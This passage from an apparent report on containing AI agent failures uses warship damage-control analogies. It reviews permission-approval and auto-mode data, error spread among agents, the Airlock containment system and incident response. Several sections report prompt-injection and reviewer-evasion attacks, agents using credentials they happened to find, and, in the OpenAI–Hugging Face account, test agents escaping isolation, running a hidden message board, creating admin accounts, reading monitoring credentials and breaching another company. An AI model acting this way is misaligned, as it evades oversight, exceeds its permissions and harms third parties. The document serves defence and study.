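A deployment also needs its own version of the Navy's log, listing every live permission with its holder, purpose, approver and expiry time. The program that issues the tokens should produce this list, because a separate document can fall out of date, as the *Helge Ingstad*'s markings did. The owner should also record controls known not to work. If PocketOS had kept such a list and someone had tested the domain token, the token's power to delete volumes would have belonged on it.

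### What Anthropic's figures measure

The simplest way to control access is to ask the user before every risky action, as Claude Code originally did. Anthropic's figures are the most detailed public evidence on how well this works, but the company has a commercial interest in showing that its automated alternative is better.

The best-known figure is that users approved about 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic's August 2026 figure was 97%. Neither figure measures how many requests users should have refused. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, and suggests this is because they examine plans more closely than permission requests. That may be true, but people can also reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently.

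A controlled experiment gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company, gave them coding work in a test environment, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Developers guarding their own work might do better, since the testers had no projects of their own at stake, but that difference is less likely to explain the decline with repetition.

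The second figure is the 84% drop in approval requests after Anthropic introduced the Claude Code sandbox. It measures interruptions, not accidents prevented. Fewer requests should leave users more alert for the ones that remain, but if the experiment is a fair guide, even alert users miss most dangerous commands.

The third figure is for auto mode, in which a separate AI model reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user. Anthropic says auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised. A typical example is using a credential it happens to find, as the PocketOS agent did.

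Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing files inside the project need no review. A quick filter checks most other actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders any it flags as potentially dangerous. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving an action. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

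| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 83% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. The cases also came from sessions at Anthropic in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

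In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but thought the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. Human reviewers can make this mistake too, but they know what they meant by their own request.

Later results are mostly favourable. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. But these commands were clearly dangerous, so the result is weak evidence about cases where the danger depends on what the user wanted.

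Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions using manual approval and 2.4% of those using auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Outside tests have had mixed results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks to get past the reviewer. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so nearly all of that resistance came from the models themselves.

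Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the least favourable figure. It reports second-hand on a stress test with 128 ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. The agent carried out many of these by editing project files, so the reviewer never saw them. The result suggests that auto mode is much weaker when the limits of the user's permission are unclear, and that a file edit can be dangerous if another system acts on the file. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's 83%, because the two tests used very different cases.

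Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Fewer interruptions help get work done, but they also give the user fewer chances to notice a mistake.

### When to ask a person

Human approval does catch some errors. Some of Anthropic's 52 real cases were recorded only because an employee refused the action. A person may also know things no reviewer can see, such as that a database with "test" in its name is now the live one.

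However, asking more often can make people less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and argues that a system that asks about 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that asks about five. Anthropic's experiment allows a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a session and five of them, spread evenly, are dangerous. If the user reviews everything, catching 17% of the dangerous actions among the first 50 and 5% after that, they will stop 0.31 dangerous actions on average. Now suppose a filter shows the user only 20 actions, including four of the dangerous ones. The user will stop 0.68 on average, more than twice as many, even though the fifth dangerous action is never reviewed.

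Attackers could exploit reviewers' fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

Approval also requires expertise, which is why Anthropic does not rely on it for Cowork's users. Even developers may not be able to tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, one short, routine-looking command ran a script whose contents the prompt did not show.

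A reviewer can also miss the forbidden combinations that Muruaga's system tracks, because the facts that make an action harmful may not be part of the action itself (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026).

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to supervise it differently from new users. They approve actions automatically about twice as often, but also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. This may use their attention better, since they can watch the direction of the work without judging every command. But they still have to notice a problem in time, which becomes harder when one person runs several agents.

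Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. People missed 86% of dangerous commands in an experiment, but it did not test how well they examine one important change with time to think, which is a different task from answering dozens of prompts a day. Human approval is probably best kept for a few irreversible actions, with automated review for the rest and fixed limits such as sandboxes in case either fails.

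Those few requests need to be clear. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds that most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line. With a prompt like that at PocketOS, Crane would have had to recognise a storage volume from its identifier. A better prompt would have shown that the volume held the live database and that the deletion would take effect immediately.

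## How failures cross from one agent to another

Water can get into an undamaged compartment even when all its doors are shut, because pipes, cables and ventilation ducts run through the bulkheads. Similarly, permissions and approvals limit what each agent does, but an agent that stays within its permissions can still pass a false result to another agent, which then acts on it.

### HMS *Audacious*

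On the morning of 27 October 1914, HMS *Audacious*, a British battleship in service for a year, struck a German mine off the north coast of Ireland. The explosion immediately flooded the port engine room and the compartments next to it. The ship leaned by up to 15 degrees, and the crew reduced this to about nine by flooding compartments on the other side. It could still make nine knots, so the captain steered for land about 25 miles away. After 15 miles, rising water forced the crew out of the remaining engine rooms. Boats took everyone off during the day, and the ship capsized twelve hours after the explosion.

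A naval review board found that water had passed through the bulkheads around badly sealed pipes and valves, through broken pipes, and through hatches that did not close properly. According to the official account in Papers Past's *HOW H.M.S. AUDACIOUS WAS LOST*, which a New Zealand newspaper printed in 1919, heavy seas also tore off or bent the ventilators on the after deck, and tons of water must have gone below.

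Porter (2024), in *Back to the drawing board*, puts more of the blame on a rushed design. Porter thinks the explosion probably damaged a bulkhead, which let water into the centre engine room, and adds that nobody had ordered the watertight doors closed when the ship sailed. We can no longer tell how much water took each route. Two months later the navy ordered extra pumps for many of its battleships and valves for their ventilation ducts, so it evidently took the smaller openings seriously. Closing the doors earlier would not have sealed the pipes on the *Audacious* or the hollow shafts on the *Helge Ingstad*.

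### Routes between agents

Suppose one agent keeps a company's supplier records and another pays its invoices. The first has no access to payments. If it copies a wrong account number into a record, the second sends money to the wrong account, and neither has exceeded its permissions. Their separate credentials put the two agents in different compartments, but a false record still passes between them.

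An error in a shared file can mislead every agent that reads the file until someone corrects it, and agents that have already read the file may keep the error. Memory makes this worse, and Anthropic points out that a growing share of what its agents read carries over between sessions, including project instructions, shared folders and the saved state of scheduled agents. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that deleting a malicious email does not clean a memory that already holds its instructions. Replacing the model does not remove a malicious skill (a saved set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task).

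Failures can also spread through messages, even ones not addressed to an agent. After the staged credential theft, Anthropic staff investigating it shared the prompt in Slack, where some internal agents could read it, so the investigation itself could have spread the failure. Anthropic concluded that investigation tools can themselves be open to attack.

A failure can also spread through services that many agents share. On the *Audacious*, the steering, hydraulics and main electrical system all depended on steam, so the flooding disabled all three. Agents may share a search index, a software repository or a connector to an outside service. A company can check a connector's code for malware and still receive harmful text through it. If the service runs on someone else's computers, it can also change after the company has approved it. Anthropic advises trying unreviewed services on fake data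 first.

Agents may also trust one another too much. A helper agent can protect the main agent by reading an untrusted web page and returning only a few facts. But if the main agent trusts the helper's report more than it would have trusted the page, it is more likely to follow any instruction that gets through the helper. Anthropic describes this as an unresolved trade-off. A strict report format should help, because a helper that can return only a date and a price might return the wrong price but could not return a paragraph of instructions.

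An agent with few permissions can therefore still be dangerous if it passes harmful instructions to other agents. In Matsuoka's main scenario, an instruction lies dormant in shared memory or a popular skill until an email activates it. Some of the affected agents can only draft text, but they can pass the instruction to agents that hold cloud credentials and can delete data.

Mixing the two kinds of agent can also sustain a spread that would die out in either group alone. If each affected agent passes the instruction to an average of 0.5 agents in its own group and 0.6 in the other, each generation of affected agents is half the size of the last when the groups are separate, but 1.1 times the size when they are connected. In Matsuoka's example, this growth factor is 1.092, and controls on outside contact and on what agents can store reduce it to 0.381. These figures are assumptions rather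 than measurements, and Matsuoka found no public incident of the whole scenario up to August 2026.

### How the arrangement of agents changes the spread

Researchers have measured how errors spread by planting one and following it from agent to agent. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, used six agents running the same model, Grok 4.3, and varied how many others each could message. In every arrangement, about a third of the agents that heard the false claim from the first agent adopted it. The first agent therefore misled an average of 0.67 others when it had two links, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the researchers let the exchange continue, and the claim reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two links and 33% when each had four or five.

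Links also let agents check one another, so removing them has a cost. Niu and colleagues model this by having each agent take a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers. If *k*\* is the number of neighbours an agent needs to be accurate enough, and each link passes on an error at an average rate *r*, a suitable number of links *k* must satisfy

*k*\* ≤ *k* < 1 ÷ *r*.

If each answer is right 65% of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. With *r* = 0.04, 16 to 24 links would work, but with *r* = 0.08 the limit is 12, so no number of links achieves both aims. The model assumes that agents make independent mistakes, but AI models tend to make the same ones, so extra links probably improve accuracy by less than this while still spreading errors. The upper limit also assumes that every new link adds messages. If an agent divides a fixed amount of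 communication among its recipients, adding recipients does not make early growth more likely.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured much wider spread in six popular frameworks for running several agents together. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some where an agent had the job of reviewing the others' work.

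How far an error spread depended on where it started. Two of the frameworks use a star arrangement, in which a supervisor exchanges messages with several workers. In both, an error that began with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

The outdated notice was unusually persuasive because the researchers put it in the agent's system instructions, which models treat as authoritative. In separate tests, they inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, and it usually reached the final output in fewer than 12% of runs. When they presented the same kind of claim as company policy, it reached the output in at least 85% of runs in five of the six frameworks. Apparent authority therefore seems to matter at least as much as how the agents are arranged.

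Repetition matters too. In the model that Xie and colleagues fitted to their results, an agent with *n* misled neighbours adopts the error in the next round with probability

1 − (1 − *β*)ⁿ,

where *β* is the chance that any one neighbour persuades it. In a mesh, where agents broadcast to one another, *β* was only 0.37, compared with 0.92 in a chain, where each agent passes its work to the next. But five misled neighbours would together persuade an agent about 90% of the time, and the error eventually reached 98% of the mesh.

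An error does more damage in material that every agent reads than when it starts with a single agent. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six arrangements of agents, using three Qwen models, on questions that required combining several documents. An error given to one agent lowered accuracy by about 2–4 percentage points on average, while the same error in the shared input lowered it by 16–27. The most capable model lost 21–33 points when the error was in the shared input, so its higher accuracy did not protect it. The smallest loss among the paper's highlighted examples was in a workflow with rounds of feedback, where accuracy fell from 34% to 28%. In a mesh running the same model, it fell from 38% to 8%.

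Supervision can help when the error starts with a worker. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) found that faulty agents reduced performance by 5.5% in a hierarchy, 10.5% in a flat group and 23.7% in a chain. In the hierarchy, the supervisor saw several versions of each answer and could choose among them. These experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the exact figures are out of date, but the pattern agrees with the low spread of errors from workers that Xie and colleagues measured. The supervisor's position makes it a good place to put checks, but also makes its own errors very damaging.

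Chains do badly partly because nothing averages out their errors. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), a chain accumulated about 1.7–1.8 times as much error as a star or mesh. In theory, averaging *k* independent errors reduces their typical size by a factor of √*k*, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all the agents share.

Arrangements of agents that readily pass on errors also pass on useful facts. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) tracked marked pieces of information through groups of agents running GPT-4.1 mini. Direct connections preserved 96–100% of the pieces, a branching tree preserved 78%, and an arrangement that merged several lines of work preserved only 50%. A designer who removes links to slow the spread of errors may therefore also lose warnings and corrections.

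*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites earlier, widely repeated measurements in which errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold under central coordination. The first figure can mean 17 times as many failed tasks only if a single agent fails less than 6% of the time, since no system can fail more than 100% of its tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes the ratio of failed tasks from a measure based on records of the agents' work, and only the second ranges from about 4 to 17.

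### How Airlock traces and cuts

A good arrangement of agents slows an error down, but someone still has to stop the error once agents have started using it. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, released in November 2026, that tries to stop only the work the error has reached. The system combines a tree of permissions with a separate record of which agents read what.

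The tree narrows permissions at each handover, much as Muruaga's rule does. A supervising program on each computer holds the credentials and handles every message and outside action, so agents cannot bypass the checks. It also logs each task, message, file read and action.

A central controller combines these logs into a graph, where an arrow from *u* to *v* means *u* influenced *v*. For example, a task may have read a file or continued a conversation that shares the same memory. Arrows often run between branches of the permission tree because two agents with different parents can read the same file.

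An alert names the faulty output, which becomes the starting set *X*₀. Airlock then follows the arrows forward with this rule:

*contaminated*(*v*) ⇔ *v* ∈ *X*₀, or ∃ (*u* → *v*) : *contaminated*(*u*) and *t*(*u*) ≤ *use*(*u* → *v*).

Here *t*(*u*) is the time *u* became contaminated, and *use*(*u* → *v*) is the time *v* used it. A task or file is contaminated if it appears in the alert or if it used something that was already contaminated. Suppose an error enters a price list at 10:05. A task that read the list at 10:00 is clean, but one that read it at 10:10 is contaminated, and so is any later task that uses the contaminated task's results.

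The controller next draws a second graph containing only unfinished work and the actions it could take next. On one side, *s*, is all the contaminated work. On the other, *t*, are the actions that need protection, such as commands to a device. Airlock looks for the cheapest set of controls *C* that leaves no path between them:

minimise Σ *c*(*a*) over *a* in *C*, so that no path from *s* to *t* remains in *G* ∖ ⋃ *T*(*a*).

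Each control *a* might pause a task, hold a message or withdraw a permission. *G* is the graph of unfinished work, *c*(*a*) is a rough estimate of the healthy work *a* would disrupt, and *T*(*a*) is the set of links *a* can close in time.

Suppose three contaminated agents send results to a fourth agent that can unlock a door. Holding the three agents would cause 6 units of disruption to healthy tasks, while withdrawing the fourth agent's permission to unlock the door would cause 4. Airlock would withdraw the permission. If many healthy tasks also needed the door, so that withdrawing the permission caused 10 units of disruption, Airlock would hold the three agents instead.

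The time limit is

*T*(*a*) = {*e* in *R*(*a*) : *now* + *β* + *L* < *d*(*e*)},

where *R*(*a*) is every link the control would close and *d*(*e*) is the earliest time that link *e* could take effect. In this formula *β* is an allowance for planning, normally 50 milliseconds, and *L* is the expected delay in reaching the computer concerned, normally 400. A control gets no credit for stopping a command due in 300 milliseconds.

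These are only estimates, and 1% of control commands to the busiest computer took about 2.3 seconds or longer. Airlock therefore adds temporary holds where the margin is small. It releases the holds it no longer needs only after every computer has confirmed its controls and the controller has read all the logs up to that point. Zhan and colleagues prove that no contaminated work can carry out a protected action after this confirmation if the alert and the logs are complete. Harmful actions can still get through between the alert and the confirmation.

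This is Airlock's minimum-cut mode. Its default mode, full quarantine, pauses all contaminated tasks and blocks their outputs without calculating a cut.

### The smart-home experiment

Zhan and colleagues tested Airlock on a household service with an assistant that answered questions and controlled a desk lamp. A planning agent gave the assistant a schedule with a wrong entry. Because all the assistant's requests shared one conversation memory, reading the schedule once affected everything it did afterwards. A separate automation agent ran two other devices and never read the schedule.

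In the late-alert test, the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then, 15 of 81 tasks were contaminated and seven faulty lamp commands had taken effect. Another 13 were still preventable, and the first of those was more than seven seconds away. Cancelling queued commands would have done little good, because the assistant had issued almost none of those 13 yet.

The table gives averages over five runs, with results for the early alert before each slash and results for the late alert after it. The early alert came before the assistant had read the schedule.

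| Response | Faulty lamp commands | Contaminated answers | Correct answers | Automation commands completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 / 13 | 45 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 0 / 13 | 0 / 33 | 45 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Stop the source's whole team | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 / 0 | 45 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
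| Airlock, minimum cut | 0 / 0 | 35.6 / 32.6 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |

Blocking the schedule was the best response to the early alert, but after the late alert it stopped none of the 13 preventable commands. By then the assistant had the schedule's contents in memory and no longer needed access to it.

At the late alert, Airlock's full quarantine did no better than stopping the whole team. The minimum cut withdrew only the assistant's permission to control the lamp, so the assistant kept answering questions, but every answer was contaminated. The researchers had chosen not to protect answers and counted even contaminated ones as work worth keeping. When they gave contaminated answers no value in a simulation with an early alert, the minimum cut blocked the schedule in all 120 runs. A company using this mode would have to decide carefully which outputs it can tolerate being wrong.

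Airlock's advantage is clearer in a larger test, in which agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar. In 161 runs with six set-ups of current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, neither full quarantine nor the minimum cut let through a wrong lamp command or announcement after the alert. When the planning agent had read a corrupted booking, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered, while the minimum cut let the assistant answer five correctly because the error concerned only one room.

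Seven-agent workflows gave a similar result. Stopping the faulty agent's team prevented all further harmful actions in only 15 of 54 runs, because other teams had already used its output. Stopping every task that might depend on the faulty agent worked in all 54 runs but typically preserved only 38% of the healthy work at risk. Both Airlock modes also worked in all 54 runs, with full quarantine typically preserving 83% of that work and the minimum cut 100%. The average gap between the two modes was small enough to be chance, but when contaminated agents kept starting new tasks, full quarantine preserved 54% and the minimum cut 100%. Full quarantine therefore seems a sensible default, with the minimum cut used for failures that spread quickly or services that must keep running.

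In a comparison using the agent framework LangGraph, returning a whole workflow to an earlier checkpoint also stopped the harm. But it preserved only 16% of the healthy work without rerunning it, and it repeated 25 external actions, which could be serious if those actions were payments.

### Conditions for Airlock to work

Airlock needs an alert, and in most of these experiments the researchers supplied a correct one that named the source. Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or time limit. They would not detect a wrong account number if the agent was allowed to enter it, so errors of that kind need another check.

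An alert may also point to a symptom rather than the source. In 36 tests, the controller always ranked the symptom first and the true source second, and started containment from the symptom. This was enough to prevent harmful actions in 27 runs. In the other nine, the source had also fed tasks on other branches, and harmful actions got through. Yu and colleagues propose improving the search by subtracting the deterioration an agent inherited from others before judging its own. In a test with one agent disabled, this method found the right agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose output had changed most.

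The logs also have to be complete. If an employee copies text from one agent's report into another agent's prompt, Airlock has no record of the connection. Agents can also communicate through a service that nobody intended for communication, as they did through a shared software repository in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.

Complete logs can make Airlock too cautious, because they record what an agent read but not whether it affected the agent's work. In a trial with three coding agents, three pieces of outdated text led Airlock to mark 11 of 22 entries on a shared board as contaminated. It also treated an agent as newly contaminated when the agent read a bad document to repair it.

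Zhan and colleagues assume that faulty agents do not try to evade Airlock. That assumption covers stale data, ordinary errors and simple injected instructions, but not an attacker who studies the system and looks for a gap in its records. The prototype also works only on a small scale. With 63 agents, the central log fell as much as two minutes behind, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided further harmful actions. Airlock did detect that it lacked information, however, and never reported that it had contained the failure.

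Even successful containment leaves the error in place. Airlock could keep the household assistant away from the lamp, but the wrong schedule stayed in the assistant's memory, and its answers would remain unreliable until someone removed the schedule.

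## Confining the damage and restoring service

A warship's crew still has work to do after the water stops spreading. The flooded compartments remain full, and the ship may be leaning or without power. Crews learn in advance the order in which to handle these problems, and most of that order also works for AI agent failures.

### The order of work on a warship

At battle stations, an American warship divides its damage-control crew into repair parties. Each covers one part of the ship and keeps its own tools there, so a single hit is unlikely to disable every party.

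Investigators from the nearest party check the damaged space and every space next to it, including those above and below, and report by telephone or messenger to damage control central. Officers there mark the damage on plans of the ship. Early reports are often incomplete, so the investigators keep going back.

The officers then choose boundaries, usually the nearest intact bulkheads and decks around the flooding. Sailors close every door, valve and duct in them, prop up any bulkhead that is bending, and watch for leaks. This can mean giving up a compartment that is only partly flooded, because the nearest intact bulkhead may be beyond it.

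With the boundaries in place, the crew tries to stop the water where it enters by plugging holes and broken pipes. Pumping before this is often hopeless. Water comes through a hole of area *a* at a depth *h* below the surface at a rate of about

*Q* = 0.6 × *a* × √(2*gh*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and 0.6 allows for the narrowing of the stream. A hole of a tenth of a square metre, three metres down, admits about 1,700 tonnes of seawater an hour. If a portable pump removes 30 tonnes an hour, the crew would need more than 50 of them to keep up. If sailors first block 95% of the hole, three pumps are enough.

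The crew then deals with the list, the ship's steady lean to one side. They can move fuel or water across the ship, or flood compartments on the high side as the crew of the *Audacious* did, but they have to know why the ship is leaning. If one side is heavier, weight on the other side balances it. But if loose water has left the ship unable to float upright, extra weight on the high side can make it lurch over that way and lean further than before.

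Crews also have to drain flooded spaces carefully, because pumping can make a ship less stable for a while. Once a full compartment is partly empty, the water left in it can move from side to side.

To restore power, sailors run emergency cables from a working generator to the pumps and steering gear. They isolate damaged circuits before turning the power on, because current in a wet or broken cable can start a fire. The jobs overlap, and the pumps may need power long before anyone has corrected the ship's tilt.

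### The *Taihō*

The Japanese aircraft carrier *Taihō* had been in service for three months when an American submarine hit her with one torpedo on 19 June 1944, during the Battle of the Philippine Sea. The torpedo cracked tanks of aviation fuel and jammed the forward aircraft lift, but the ship kept up her speed, and the crew covered the lift opening with planks so that aircraft could keep flying.

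Petrol vapour collected in the lift well and the hangar. Naval histories generally say that an inexperienced damage-control officer ordered the ventilation turned to full power and doors and hatches opened to clear the fumes. This carried the vapour into parts of the ship that had been free of it. About six hours after the torpedo hit, a huge explosion tore the ship apart, and she sank two hours later.

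The order was natural, since enough fresh air does remove fumes, but too little can make them explosive. Petrol vapour burns only when it makes up between roughly 1.4% and 7.6% of the air. Suppose a space of 100 cubic metres contains 20% vapour, which is too rich to burn. Mixing this with clean air until it fills 400 cubic metres lowers the vapour to 5%, which can explode. The crew would have to spread it through more than 1,400 cubic metres to make it safe, and the *Taihō*'s tanks were still leaking.

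The ventilation order was probably not the only mistake. The planks had closed one large opening to the outside air, and nobody had stopped the leak. The crew of the American carrier *Yorktown* had done better at Midway two years earlier by draining the fuel lines and filling them with carbon dioxide before an attack.

A team responding to an agent failure can repeat the *Taihō* crew's mistake by moving contaminated material into clean systems. If they restart a misled agent on a new machine with its old memory, the false information goes with it. If they switch to a standby database that copies every change from the damaged one, the standby may already contain the same deletions. Automatic retries can also do harm. Jarmak warns that they add load to a shared service when it has the least capacity to spare, and recommends limiting retries and reserving some capacity for recovery.

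### The order of work for agents

In April 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its incident-response guidance in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. The 2012 edition described a four-phase cycle. The new one treats preparation and improvement as continuous work, and divides incident handling into detecting, responding and recovering. It applies to computer systems in general, so a team that runs agents has to work out the agent-specific details itself.

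In the online shop example, the agent begins refunding the wrong customers at 2 p.m., and at 2:03 someone notices and stops its process. By then, 200 refunds are in the payment queue. The agent holds a token that lasts until 2:10, has scheduled another batch for 2 a.m., and has sent 40 emails promising customers money. Stopping the process changes none of this, because each item now depends on some other system.

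| What remains | Why it still works | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's token | The payment service checks the token and does not know whether the agent is running | Revoking it where it was issued |
| Accounts or tokens the agent created | They have their own identities | Finding each one and removing it |
| The 2 a.m. job | A separate scheduler will start it | Disabling it in the scheduler |
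| The queued refunds | The queue delivers them whether or not the sender still exists | Holding the queue |
| The sent emails | The customers have them | Nothing; the shop can only send a correction |

Besides raising an alarm, detection therefore has to show responders which agent is at fault, what credentials it holds, what else has used its output, and when it last worked properly. Airlock's record of what each task read would provide part of this information.

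The shop should pause the agent if possible rather than kill it, because ending the process erases whatever the agent held only in working memory. But if the shop gives the work to a replacement, the paused agent might later resume and continue the same work. Jarmak's solution is to number each assignment. The replacement gets a higher number, and the payment service refuses any request with an older one. The payment service has to make this check because the old agent cannot be relied on to detect that its authority has ended. Requests with the current number must still pass the usual checks.

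Revoking the token takes effect at once if the service looks up every token in a central list. A service that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting it until it expires. Replacing the key that signs the tokens cuts off the agent immediately, but it also cuts off every other agent whose tokens are signed with that key. The shop can avoid this by giving each agent its own credential and keeping tokens short-lived.

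Holding the queue is better than deleting it, because some of the 200 refunds may be genuine. Someone can release those after checking them.

To preserve evidence, responders should copy the logs, the agent's memory and the contents of the queue before they rebuild anything. This step has no real equivalent for a crew trying to keep a ship afloat. Revoking a credential destroys none of this evidence, so responders can do it before they finish copying. NIST also advises teams to protect the integrity of the records and to keep track of what investigators did.

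Operators revoke the agent's credentials before restoring data, for the same reason that sailors plug a hole before pumping. If the credentials still work, the agent or someone who stole them can damage the restored data again. NIST advises checking that backups are sound before using them and checking the restored system before declaring the recovery finished.

Someone whose own project isn't late should then decide whether to restart the agent. That person should first ask why the failure happened, whether the same action is now blocked, and how a recurrence would be detected. In July 2026, OpenAI restarted work after a repair that had fixed only part of the problem.

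### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The models that broke into Hugging Face were working through ExploitGym, a set of tasks that tests how well models can find and exploit software flaws. The isolation around the test failed because the models found previously unknown flaws in a shared service it relied on.

OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
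|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a shared software repository as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After the repository crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
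| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face and told the company |
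| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part publicly |

People at OpenAI saw the message board twice before July, but the leaders of the 5 July response did not know about it or understand its importance. Similarly, information about the Norwegian frigates' hollow shafts existed, but the people who later had to make decisions lacked it.

The July rebuild removed exposed credentials and blocked the route that responders had identified. It also happened to erase the message board. Even so, agents were back on the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. (That uses the technical report's time for the rebuild, early on 6 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts it on 8 July in its timeline.)

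The rebuild had not changed the agents or the test. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The model mainly responsible had also trained partly while the earlier message board and internet access were available, and a clean repository could not remove anything it had learned from them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, and only later saw how much it resulted from models resorting to improper strategies on hard tasks.

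The repair of 5–6 July was a sensible response to a flaw in one piece of software. Restarting the same kind of test the next day was a weak decision, at least in hindsight, because nobody had yet explained why agents kept attacking the repository.

#### Detection and containment

OpenAI did not immediately suspect its own models after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later concerned a separate incident in which agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert, but Hugging Face had already found and stopped the intrusion on its own systems.

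Responders at OpenAI made the connection when they found Hugging Face credentials in files they had saved from an outside account that the agents used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six workloads that agents had started, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They stopped ExploitGym everywhere, cut off network access, and later removed the shared service from that part of the research environment. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of models, but on 29 July they found one last version still in use and shut that down too.

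Agents had also left behind a way back in. On 19 July, a different internal model, working on a separate test, found key material stored by earlier agents and used it to create new administrator credentials. Revoking the old credentials one by one would not have prevented this. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders cannot fully trust a monitoring system if the agents it monitors have its credentials.

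### Hugging Face's investigation

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses language models to sort security signals. A combination of several signals revealed the problem, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then had to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first tried leading models run by other companies, but the models' safety rules blocked the work because a request containing real attack commands looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or an investigator.

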